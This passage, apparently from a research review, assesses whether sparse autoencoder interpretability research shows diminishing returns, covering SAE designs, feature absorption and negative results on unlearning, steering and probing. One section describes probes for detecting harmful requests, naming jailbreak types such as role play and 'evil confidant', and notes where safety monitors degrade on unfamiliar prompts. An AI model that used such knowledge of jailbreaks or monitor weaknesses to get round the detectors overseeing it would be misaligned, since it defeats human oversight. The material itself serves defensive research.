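Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 24 of 60 papers from the earlier period are alone in their class. The estimate is 24 / 60, or 0.40. If only 9 of 60 papers from the later period are alone in their class, the estimate falls to 0.15. If about half a dozen classes in each sample contain exactly two papers, each estimate has a standard error of a little under 0.1. The fall from 0.40 to 0.15 is then about twice the standard error of the difference, which is fairly convincing, but a fall from 0.25 to 0.15 could easily be chance.

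The later estimate also needs a correction, because a class can be rare in the later sample and common in the earlier one. If 4 of the 9 lone papers belong to classes that already appeared in the earlier sample, only 5 of the 60 papers are new, which lowers the estimate to about 0.08.

The formula assumes that papers are random draws from a fixed population, but authors read each other's work and follow up good ideas. When ten papers follow up one breakthrough, they all fall into the same class and lower the estimate, possibly just when the agenda's prospects are best. The formula also gives every new class the same weight, whether it is a minor variation or the idea that rescues the method. Finally, the estimate depends heavily on how finely the coder divides the classes, as the SAE designs will show.

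### SAE designs in order of date

New designs are a good place to look for redundancy in SAE research, because a paper that proposes one usually names a defect and a remedy. These are the main ones up to the end of 2024:

| Design | Defect targeted | Change | Gain claimed | Shown outside reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-penalised (2023) | Neurons respond to unrelated things | Sparse dictionary with a penalty on the latents' sizes | Latents are easier to interpret than neurons | Yes, with interpretability scores and causal tests |
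| Gated (April 2024) | The penalty shrinks the latents | Penalise the choice of latents but not their strength | Comparable reconstruction with half as many active latents | Tested, with no significant gain in interpretability |
| TopK (June 2024) | Shrinkage, awkward tuning and dead latents | Keep the k largest latents for each token | Better reconstruction than L1, similar to Gated | Yes, with better probing than L1 |
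| JumpReLU (July 2024) | Shrinkage | Learn a threshold for each latent | Better reconstruction than Gated and TopK | Main claim is about reconstruction |
| BatchTopK (December 2024) | TopK gives every token the same number of latents | Share the budget across a batch of tokens | Better reconstruction than TopK | Mixed results on the model's predictions |
| Matryoshka (December 2024) | General latents develop gaps | Train nested dictionaries together | Far fewer gaps | Yes, with slightly worse reconstruction |

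Shrinkage is the bias that lowered the latent from 4 to 3.5 in the first section's worked example. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) splits the encoder in two to remove it. One part determines which latents are active, the other determines how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. The reconstructions were no longer systematically too small. The Gated SAE also beat L1 SAEs whose dictionaries were made 50% larger to equalise training compute.

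Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had people rate the interpretability of 342 latents, nearly all without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the researchers concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable.

TopK came next. Gao and colleagues took the idea from a 2013 paper on autoencoders, so it was new to the agenda but not to machine learning. They said that better reconstruction at a given sparsity was not the end goal, and they tested the latents in other ways. On 61 datasets with known properties, such as the language of a text, single TopK latents generally did better than single latents from ReLU SAEs. Simple text patterns also captured over 1.5 times as much of the TopK latents' activity as of the ReLU latents', with slightly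 lower precision.

In *Jumping Ahead* (July 2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The jump gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so they used an approximate one. The same approximation also let them penalise the number of active latents directly rather than the total size of their activations. The design closely resembles the Gated one, and the Gated paper had already pointed out that its encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU when its two parts share weights.

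In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda kept the n × k largest latents across a batch of n tokens, so that complicated tokens could use more latents than simple ones. BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than TopK at every k they tried. But when the model ran on the reconstructions, BatchTopK preserved its predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16. After training, there is no batch to select from, so BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, which again makes it a JumpReLU.

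Three designs published within about eight months have nearly the same encoder. TopK is similar, since keeping the k largest latents amounts to using a threshold that varies by token. None of the four papers is redundant by the strict rule, and TopK added useful evidence beyond reconstruction. But all four deal with how to choose the active latents and how strong to make them. The later gains are mostly in reconstruction, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs were not clearly better at probing. Returns on this problem were therefore probably falling by the end of 2024.

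### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a different problem, which they called feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept develops gaps. For example, a latent might be active on every word that starts with E except "elephant", because a separate elephant latent is active instead. This differs from the splitting of the base64 latent in the first section, where several specific latents replace a general one. In absorption, the general latent remains and looks reliable, but it has unexpected exceptions.

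Rewarding sparsity leads to absorption. Suppose "starts with E" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions, and the activation for the word "elephant" contains one unit of each. A dictionary with a latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct this activation. If the elephant latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself. This halves the number of active latents, so training favours the second dictionary, even though its E latent stays off for a word that starts with E.

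Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct answers are known. They trained a linear probe on the model's raw activations and found the latents that best matched it. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly, but on which those latents stayed off and another latent carried the information. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. This weakened the hope of a complete list of features, because the latents for general features became less reliable as dictionaries grew.

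### Two Matryoshka proposals in one month

Three months later, two researchers published the same remedy. Noa Nabeshima's post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* came first. Bart Bussmann commented that he had been working on something very similar, would publish it the following week, and would like to collaborate or at least avoid duplicate work. His post with Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, *Learning Multi Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, describes the work as independent and parallel, including the choice of name. Both researchers had taken the name and the idea from an older technique for training nested representations. Nabeshima and Bussmann then wrote a paper with Nanda and Adam Karvonen, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), and decided the order of their own names by a coin flip.

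A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activations several times, first with only the earliest latents in its dictionary, then with larger sets that each include the previous one, up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the errors. In the elephant example, suppose the smallest set contains the E latent but not the elephant latent. If the E latent is active on "elephant", the small set misses one unit, for a squared error of 1. If it stays off, the small set misses both units, for a squared error of 2. Leaving a gap now increases the error, so training pushes the general latents to cover all their cases while later latents add the detail.

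This is clearly a multiple. If Nabeshima had done something else that autumn, the idea would have arrived a week later. But the two projects overlapped less than their names suggest. Nabeshima used a toy model and a small language model trained on children's stories, and listed larger models and top-k methods as open questions. Bussmann had already combined the idea with BatchTopK and run it on Gemma 2 2B. Each project served as a replication of the other, and the joint paper used both. A careless count would still be badly wrong, because the two posts, the preprint and the conference version are four documents that present one idea.

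### Why a small change worked

Matryoshka greatly reduced absorption by changing a few lines of the loss and leaving the encoder alone. Judged by the size of that change, it would look like another small improvement. On a Gemma 2 2B layer with an average of 40 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed one latent to represent each first letter, compared with about three for BatchTopK. Explained variance was lower, at 70% instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

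The gain was large because earlier designs had not addressed the cause of absorption. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all changed how an SAE selects latents, but still trained it to reconstruct well with few active latents, and absorption is an efficient way to do that. Nabeshima pointed out that an SAE without absorption needs more active latents for the same accuracy, so reducing absorption will normally make an SAE look worse in the standard comparison. Someone classifying papers by reconstruction results alone would have counted Matryoshka as a step backwards.

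Chanin and colleagues had also helped by naming the defect and providing a test for it. The nesting technique had existed since 2022, but there was little reason to apply it to SAEs until someone had described absorption. Their paper may have contributed as much to the eventual gain as the papers that solved the problem.

Other claims for Matryoshka are weaker. Its advantage at isolating concepts rests on the SCR and TPP scores, which Chanin's later audit recommends abandoning. The December post describes its probing results as mixed, though the joint paper reports better probing than BatchTopK at every sparsity level. Matryoshka was also among the designs that did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The features in that data had no hierarchy, so the test provides little evidence about absorption, but it shows that fixing absorption isn't enough for an SAE to learn the right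 dictionary.

Nesting doesn't always fix absorption, either. A commenter on Nabeshima's post noted that it works only if the SAE learns the general feature first. Suppose the general feature is present 30% of the time at strength 2, and the specific one 15% of the time at strength 10. Missing the general feature adds 0.3 × 2², or 1.2, to the average squared error, while missing the specific one adds 0.15 × 10², or 15. The smallest dictionary will therefore probably learn the specific feature, with the general one mixed into it. *HiPACE* (September 2026), a theoretical analysis, has a related gap, because its argument for why nesting helps depends on assuming that the smallest dictionary picks out the general feature.

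Other groups adopted Matryoshka SAEs anyway. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, which cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies Matryoshka SAEs to a medical model. Adoption is better evidence of a real contribution than the size of the change, although some adopters may have relied on the same doubtful scores.

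A forecast made by counting papers in November 2024 would have missed Matryoshka, the best result of the year, because the recent designs looked like a series of shrinking improvements. This doesn't refute the method, since even a 0.15 chance of a new class means one appears about once in every seven papers. But a run of small improvements is better evidence about the problem they all address than about the whole agenda.

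### Designs since 2025

Some later designs again changed how the active latents are chosen. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe Top-AFA (2025), which uses a geometric approximation to set the number of active latents for each input, and AdaptiveK (2026), which sets that number by predicting how complex the input is. Both address the same defect as BatchTopK. GBA (2026) adjusts how often groups of latents become active. On artificial data with 128 known features, it recovered all of them when its assumed range of frequencies was right and 3.9% when the range was wrong. This evidence doesn't rely on reconstruction, but it covers only artificial features, and nobody knows the right frequencies for a real model.

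Other work followed up Matryoshka. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also deals with general and specific features, but uses matching pursuit, an old algorithm that picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Its tests on artificial data extend Bussmann's code. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared Matryoshka with cutting an ordinary SAE down to its most important latents. They addressed a different problem, the cost of training SAEs in several sizes, and found that the importance of latents in an ordinary SAE follows a power law. They proposed no new way to train an SAE, but their paper is not redundant by the rules above.

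A third group of papers targeted defects that the 2024 designs had mostly not addressed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that Matryoshka doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps BatchTopK's way of choosing latents and adds a separate timescale for each one, since some properties of a text last for a single word and others for pages. It was not the first to look beyond single tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers that build the order of the text into the dictionary.

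It would be nice to compare 2024 with 2025 and 2026 using the Good–Turing estimate, but the choice of classes gets in the way. Take just the six proposals of 2024 after the L1 design, counting the two Matryoshka posts separately:

| How the coder divides them | Papers alone in their class | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By the part of the design they change, as in Lamsiyah and colleagues' codebook | 0 of 6 | 0 |
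| By the encoder they end up with, and nesting | 1 of 6 (TopK) | 0.17 |
| By the specific mechanism they introduce | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

Six papers are far too few for a real estimate, but a larger sample would have the same problem. The coder has to fix the classes in advance, apply the same ones to both periods and check whether finer or coarser classes reverse the trend.

Without a proper random sample, we can draw only a limited conclusion from the designs. Work on choosing active latents shows the expected signs of diminishing returns, and people were still publishing on it in 2026. Work on the structure of the dictionary was still producing new problems and mechanisms. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, at least 22 studies changed that structure, while 8 changed how an SAE allocates its latents. It is less clear whether the newer designs also produce better results. Lamsiyah and colleagues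 note that the gains reported for several of them, including AdaptiveK and GBA, do not establish that they recover meaningful features in a real language model.

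## Reading a run of negative results

When separate groups compare a method with simpler ones on practical tasks and find no advantage, their results are more direct evidence about an agenda's returns than weak metrics or repetitive papers. SAE research had a run of such negative results between October 2024 and March 2025, from four studies covering unlearning, steering, probing and the detection of harmful requests.

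Interpreting a run of negative results involves sorting them by the claim they test, checking that each comparison was fair, estimating how many of them are independent, and considering what researchers left unpublished. Even then, a negative result only measures how good a method is at one moment. It can't show that returns have fallen, because the same baselines might have beaten SAEs just as easily in 2023.

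### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used WMDP-bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Because a model can guess the right answer to a four-option question, they kept only the questions it got right in all 24 orders of the options. For the older model, Gemma 2B, that left 172 questions.

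They looked for latents that were often active on text about bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a fixed negative value, because setting it to zero did not help. In one example, a latent for natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability when this latent was set to zero, but gave a wrong answer with over 99% probability when it was set to about −20.

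The baseline was RMU, which fine-tunes the model's weights to distort its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography, but seemed to do less to its predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE training or their way of intervening would have to change a lot before SAEs were competitive.

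This is a milder failure than later summaries suggest. The baseline, RMU, also had an odd side effect. Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about sparse autoencoders.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods of steering and detection on two Gemma 2 models. For each of four model layers, it used 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. This should favour SAEs, since every concept supposedly has its own latent. The supervised methods could learn each concept from 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept.

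In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to make it bring in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method that makes the model mention the bridge still scores zero if the answer is gibberish.

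For detection, the score is the chance that a random text containing the concept ranks above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Uses the labelled texts? | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Yes | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.543 | 0.938 |
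| Difference in means | Yes | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | No | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the labelled texts | Yes | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains a small number of added weights. Difference in means finds a direction by taking the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns a single direction for both tasks.

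Prompting steers far better than SAEs, so anyone who steers with an SAE needs a reason not to use a prompt instead. The detection result is less damning. Choosing each latent with the labelled texts instead of its published label closes 90% of the gap between SAEs and the best method, so most of that failure came from bad labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Better selection didn't improve steering, though. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered even worse than the SAEs. Of the methods tested on both tasks, only prompting, difference in means and ReFT-r1 beat the SAEs on both.

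Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They find that SAE steering comes close to LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure both selects and labels the latents. LoRA's score of 0.615 is almost four times the original SAE score, so the 2025 result seems to have understated what SAEs can do. But 0.615 is still well below the score for prompting, and the procedure needs labelled data, which SAEs are attractive partly for not requiring.

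### Probing with scarce or faulty data

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help a probe when data were poor, and not when good data were plentiful. An SAE's latents leave out some of what the activations contain, but a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise, which could outweigh the lost information when data are poor.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B with their 113 datasets, using five ordinary kinds of classifier as baselines. For each dataset, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The change in test score measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. This design is good because it prevents anyone from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

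With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The harder conditions did not help:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
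| Shifted data | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On one of the shifted datasets, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the test text was in French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so it had matched the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

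Some early results had looked better for SAEs. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baselines a good way of combining tokens too, and the share fell to 8.7%. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, its two lead authors, said that promising results had repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline.

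This pattern suggests that some early successes may have come from weak comparisons rather than real gains. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was weak, because its method of combining tokens worked badly in their own tests. They could not check this because they did not have Anthropic's dataset.

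### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the result most closely tied to safety. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's refusals). They hoped that probes using a few SAE latents would handle jailbreaks absent from the training data better than ordinary probes would.

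The training set had 4,046 prompts, including four kinds of jailbreak, such as role play and a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. It also had harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources. It included two jailbreaks held out from training, "evil confidant" and one by a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny. It also included two new kinds of harmless prompt that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

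A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution, on the same scale as the detection scores above. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had expected the opposite. They then fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data, in case the originals had missed concepts specific to conversations, which closed about half the gap.

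A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the real activations, so using only a few latents was just part of the problem. The probe on the reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower out of distribution. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, which are the ones a safety monitor would most need to handle.

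The test had little room for a positive result, since no method could improve much on 0.999. The team would have counted a similar score as a success if the SAE probe worked in a meaningfully different way, but a task on which linear probes struggle would have been more informative. SAEs also helped the baseline. The team looked at which latents separated the two classes and noticed that only the harmless training data contained questions. They removed such accidental clues, which gave the linear probe less chance to learn them.

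One commenter objected that the comparison was unfair. Given clean labelled data for a concept, training a linear probe is nearly the best way to find it, while an SAE can only lose information. The model's own concept of harm may also differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then do worse on the benchmark, even though that concept is the one that helps predict the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

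Anyone who raises this objection concedes that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting something people have already defined and labelled, which covers many uses of monitoring. The objection also doesn't explain the main surprise, which was that the supervised probe generalised almost perfectly to unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better on familiar prompts but to learn clues that failed on unfamiliar ones. Afterwards, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have done better, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts.

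### Discovering concepts and coping without labels

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Position*. In all four studies, the method has to detect, insert or remove a concept that someone has named, and prompts and labelled data already work well for that. *Position* argues that SAEs are better suited to tasks where nobody can name the concept in advance, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. An SAE supplies a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher selects the ones that predict clicks.

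An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to come up with hypotheses than when they use it as a detector, where each of its mistakes is a detection error. Once the latent has given them a concept, they can label headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the SAE again.

Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, though they cite some newer positive results there. They also accept that their argument won't persuade someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts. That is a large concession for safety, because a company that wants to block requests for bioweapons, for example, already knows which concept it is looking for.

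Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the published results, but they drew it after seeing those results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. One of their two main positive examples, on how a model plans a rhyme, used a method closely related to SAEs, so it counts only if the agenda is defined broadly enough to include that method. Discoveries made with SAEs also need to be compared with what simpler methods can find. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and another that revealed that AI-written texts ended with full stops more often than human ones. Logistic regression could expose both problems too, although the latents made the work easier. The headline study that Peng and colleagues cite did include baselines, and its method outperformed them.

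Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, defended a different use in the comments on Smith and colleagues' post. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of it came from cases where people know what the problem is but can't get data that isolates it.

His example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the available data, nobody can use it to train a probe for gender alone. But a person can read the descriptions of the latents and switch off the ones about gender. Marks and his colleagues had done this in an earlier paper.

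He conceded that people who saw SAEs as a step towards an exhaustive and accurate account of a model probably did need to update a lot. He himself saw SAEs as a kind of clustering with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. He also noted that simply deleting certain tokens worked well on the biographies, so the task was easier than he had thought, and this made him less confident that his method would work on harder ones. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, since a team with the resources for interpretability work could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

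Even so, the four studies did not test a use that Marks identified. Because the concept is known, this use falls outside those that Peng and colleagues recommend, but a linear probe loses its usual advantage without suitable labels. The closest existing test is SAEBench's spurious correlation removal, one of the two scores that Chanin recommends abandoning, so there is little reliable evidence yet on whether sparse autoencoders help here.

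### Tests of the original hope

These results don't show whether SAEs can produce the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted, since even a perfect list might do worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. An imperfect list might also be a good tool. Two other studies tested directly whether SAEs can produce a complete list.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units can't be split into smaller ones. To test completeness, the paper adds latents from a large SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE trained on the same activations. If a latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacks, adding it should improve the reconstruction. If the smaller SAE already has that information, adding the latent counts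 it twice and should make the reconstruction worse.

They found both kinds. In one pair of SAEs trained on GPT-2, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller one's 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had missed what these latents represent, rather than representing it coarsely, and adding latents like these to it tended to improve its reconstruction. The same happened at each increase in size, up to 12,288 latents.

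To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

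The cause is similar to that of feature absorption. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only the blue-square latent. Training for sparsity favours the second arrangement, so larger SAEs will not necessarily get closer to the basic units.

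The evidence that latents are not atomic is suggestive but incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. The study covered two fairly small models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and say SAEs may still be useful without them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) examined whether the features an SAE learns are unique. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then used an algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted two latents as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions matched, with a cosine similarity of at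 least 0.7.

Only 30% of latents were shared between training runs for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single training run leaves out interpretable concepts that another would include.

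The overlap rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. SAEs with the older L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap between small L1 SAEs on GPT-2. But on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, TopK recovered the true features best. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE is correct, though two SAEs that disagree this much cannot both be complete lists of the model's features.

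These results mean that anyone inspecting a model for deception can take almost no reassurance from a missing latent, because an SAE trained from a different random start might have produced it. This is much less of a problem for the use Peng and colleagues propose, which is looking for hypotheses, because a researcher can use whatever latents an SAE produces without assuming that they cover everything.

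### How many independent results are there?

It is tempting to count the studies and treat each as a separate vote. But studies can share mistakes if they share people, models or SAEs, and these six overlap a lot:

| Study | People shared with another study here | Language models | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | Conmy | Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B | Their own, Gemma Scope |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |
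| Kantamneni and colleagues | Rajamanoharan, Nanda | Mainly Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Gemma Scope, Llama Scope |
| Smith and colleagues | Conmy, Rajamanoharan, Nanda | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, and versions trained on chat data |
| Leask and colleagues | Nanda | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Their own, Gemma Scope |
| Paulo and Belrose | None | Llama 3 8B, Pythia 160M and others | Their own |

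All four usefulness studies relied heavily on Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed. Since a different seed can produce quite different latents, some of the failures might be specific to those SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their core results on Llama.

There is a simple correction for overlap. Suppose n measurements have equal error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent measurements has variance s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative:

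m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose there are five negative results, each twice as likely if SAEs are not useful as if they are. If the results are independent, the combined evidence that SAEs are not useful is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1. If they are correlated at 0.5, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent results, and the evidence is 2 to the power of 1.7, or about 3 to 1. The likelihoods and the correlation are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how strongly the errors in these studies are related.

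| Assumed correlation | Independent results | Combined evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 to 1 |

Someone who started at even odds would end up about 97% confident that SAEs are not useful if they ignored the overlap, but only about 76% confident if they assumed a correlation of 0.5. Raising 2 to the power of m is exact only under simplifying assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, but ignoring overlap leads to overconfidence even without them.

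With a correlation of 0.5, no number of studies can be worth more than two independent ones. A sixth study of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence from 3.2:1 to 3.3:1, while one with unrelated errors would double it to about 6:1. A funder who wants to know whether SAEs are useful should therefore pay for a test by a new team on other models and SAEs before another probing study on Gemma Scope.

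The right correlation also depends on the claim. A moderate correlation seems reasonable for the claim that current SAEs are worse than baselines at acting on known concepts, because the four studies used different tasks and baselines. But if the claim is that SAEs are not useful for anything, all four could be wrong for the reason Peng and colleagues give, so they should count as little more than one result.

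Shared authors are less of a problem here than shared SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda had helped develop several SAE designs, so they had reasons to hope for good results. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Negative results are somewhat more credible when they go against the researchers' hopes, although the same researchers can still repeat a mistake.

### Results that nobody published

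Counting published studies can also mislead because failures are usually less likely to be published than successes. A team that tries SAEs on a task and finds nothing may decide that it made a mistake, or that nobody would care, and not publish the result.

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on downstream tasks. They knew of only two: Farrell and colleagues' work on unlearning, and a 2024 paper which found that SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography. They could also name only three cases in which SAEs had helped on such tasks, with baselines of varying quality. The shortage on both sides suggests that few people had made serious comparisons, despite the large number of papers about SAEs, rather than that SAEs seldom failed or that people seldom published failures.

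The bias can also favor negative results. Once an agenda is famous, a paper showing that it fails becomes interesting, and a researcher with a competing method has a reason to include it as a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues introduced their own method alongside AxBench and put the failure of SAEs in the paper's subtitle. A moderator who promoted the DeepMind post to a wider audience praised it partly for reporting negative results. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but by spring 2025 researchers no longer had a reason to hide negative results on SAEs.

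A change in which results are fashionable to publish could look like a change in how well SAEs work. Suppose 20 teams try SAEs on different tasks, and SAEs help on 4 of them. If all 4 successes but only 2 of the 16 failures are published, SAEs seem to work 67% of the time. If negative results then become fashionable, and all 16 failures but only 2 successes are published, SAEs seem to work 11% of the time. The true rate is 20% in both cases.

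The best protection against selective reporting is to give more weight to studies that fixed a large set of tasks in advance and reported all of them. Readers can then see how SAEs did on each of 113 datasets or on average over 500 concepts, even though they can't see the projects that other teams abandoned. It also helps to ask researchers what they tried and dropped. The DeepMind post included several findings that the team did not think would make a good paper, and its main negative result might otherwise have stayed inside the company.

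## Counting entrants

An entrant is a researcher or group publishing on the agenda for the first time. It is easier to count entrants than to see what they achieve. People can keep joining an agenda long after its marginal return has fallen, though a growing number of entrants may often be a good sign. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) cites a 2020 study of language-processing research by Mohammad, who concluded that a field is in good health if it attracts more researchers every year.

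### Why people join when returns are falling

Suppose an agenda has 20 open problems and each researcher picks one at random. If n researchers are already there, the chance that the next one picks a problem nobody else is working on is 0.95ⁿ. That is 60% with 10 researchers, 36% with 20 and 13% with 40. But if the first 20 researchers uncover 20 more problems, the 40 researchers have 40 problems to choose from, and the chance is 0.975⁴⁰, which is still 36%. Growing from 20 researchers to 40 therefore cuts the next researcher's chance of doing something new by nearly two thirds if the number of problems stays fixed, but doesn't reduce it if the number of problems also doubles.

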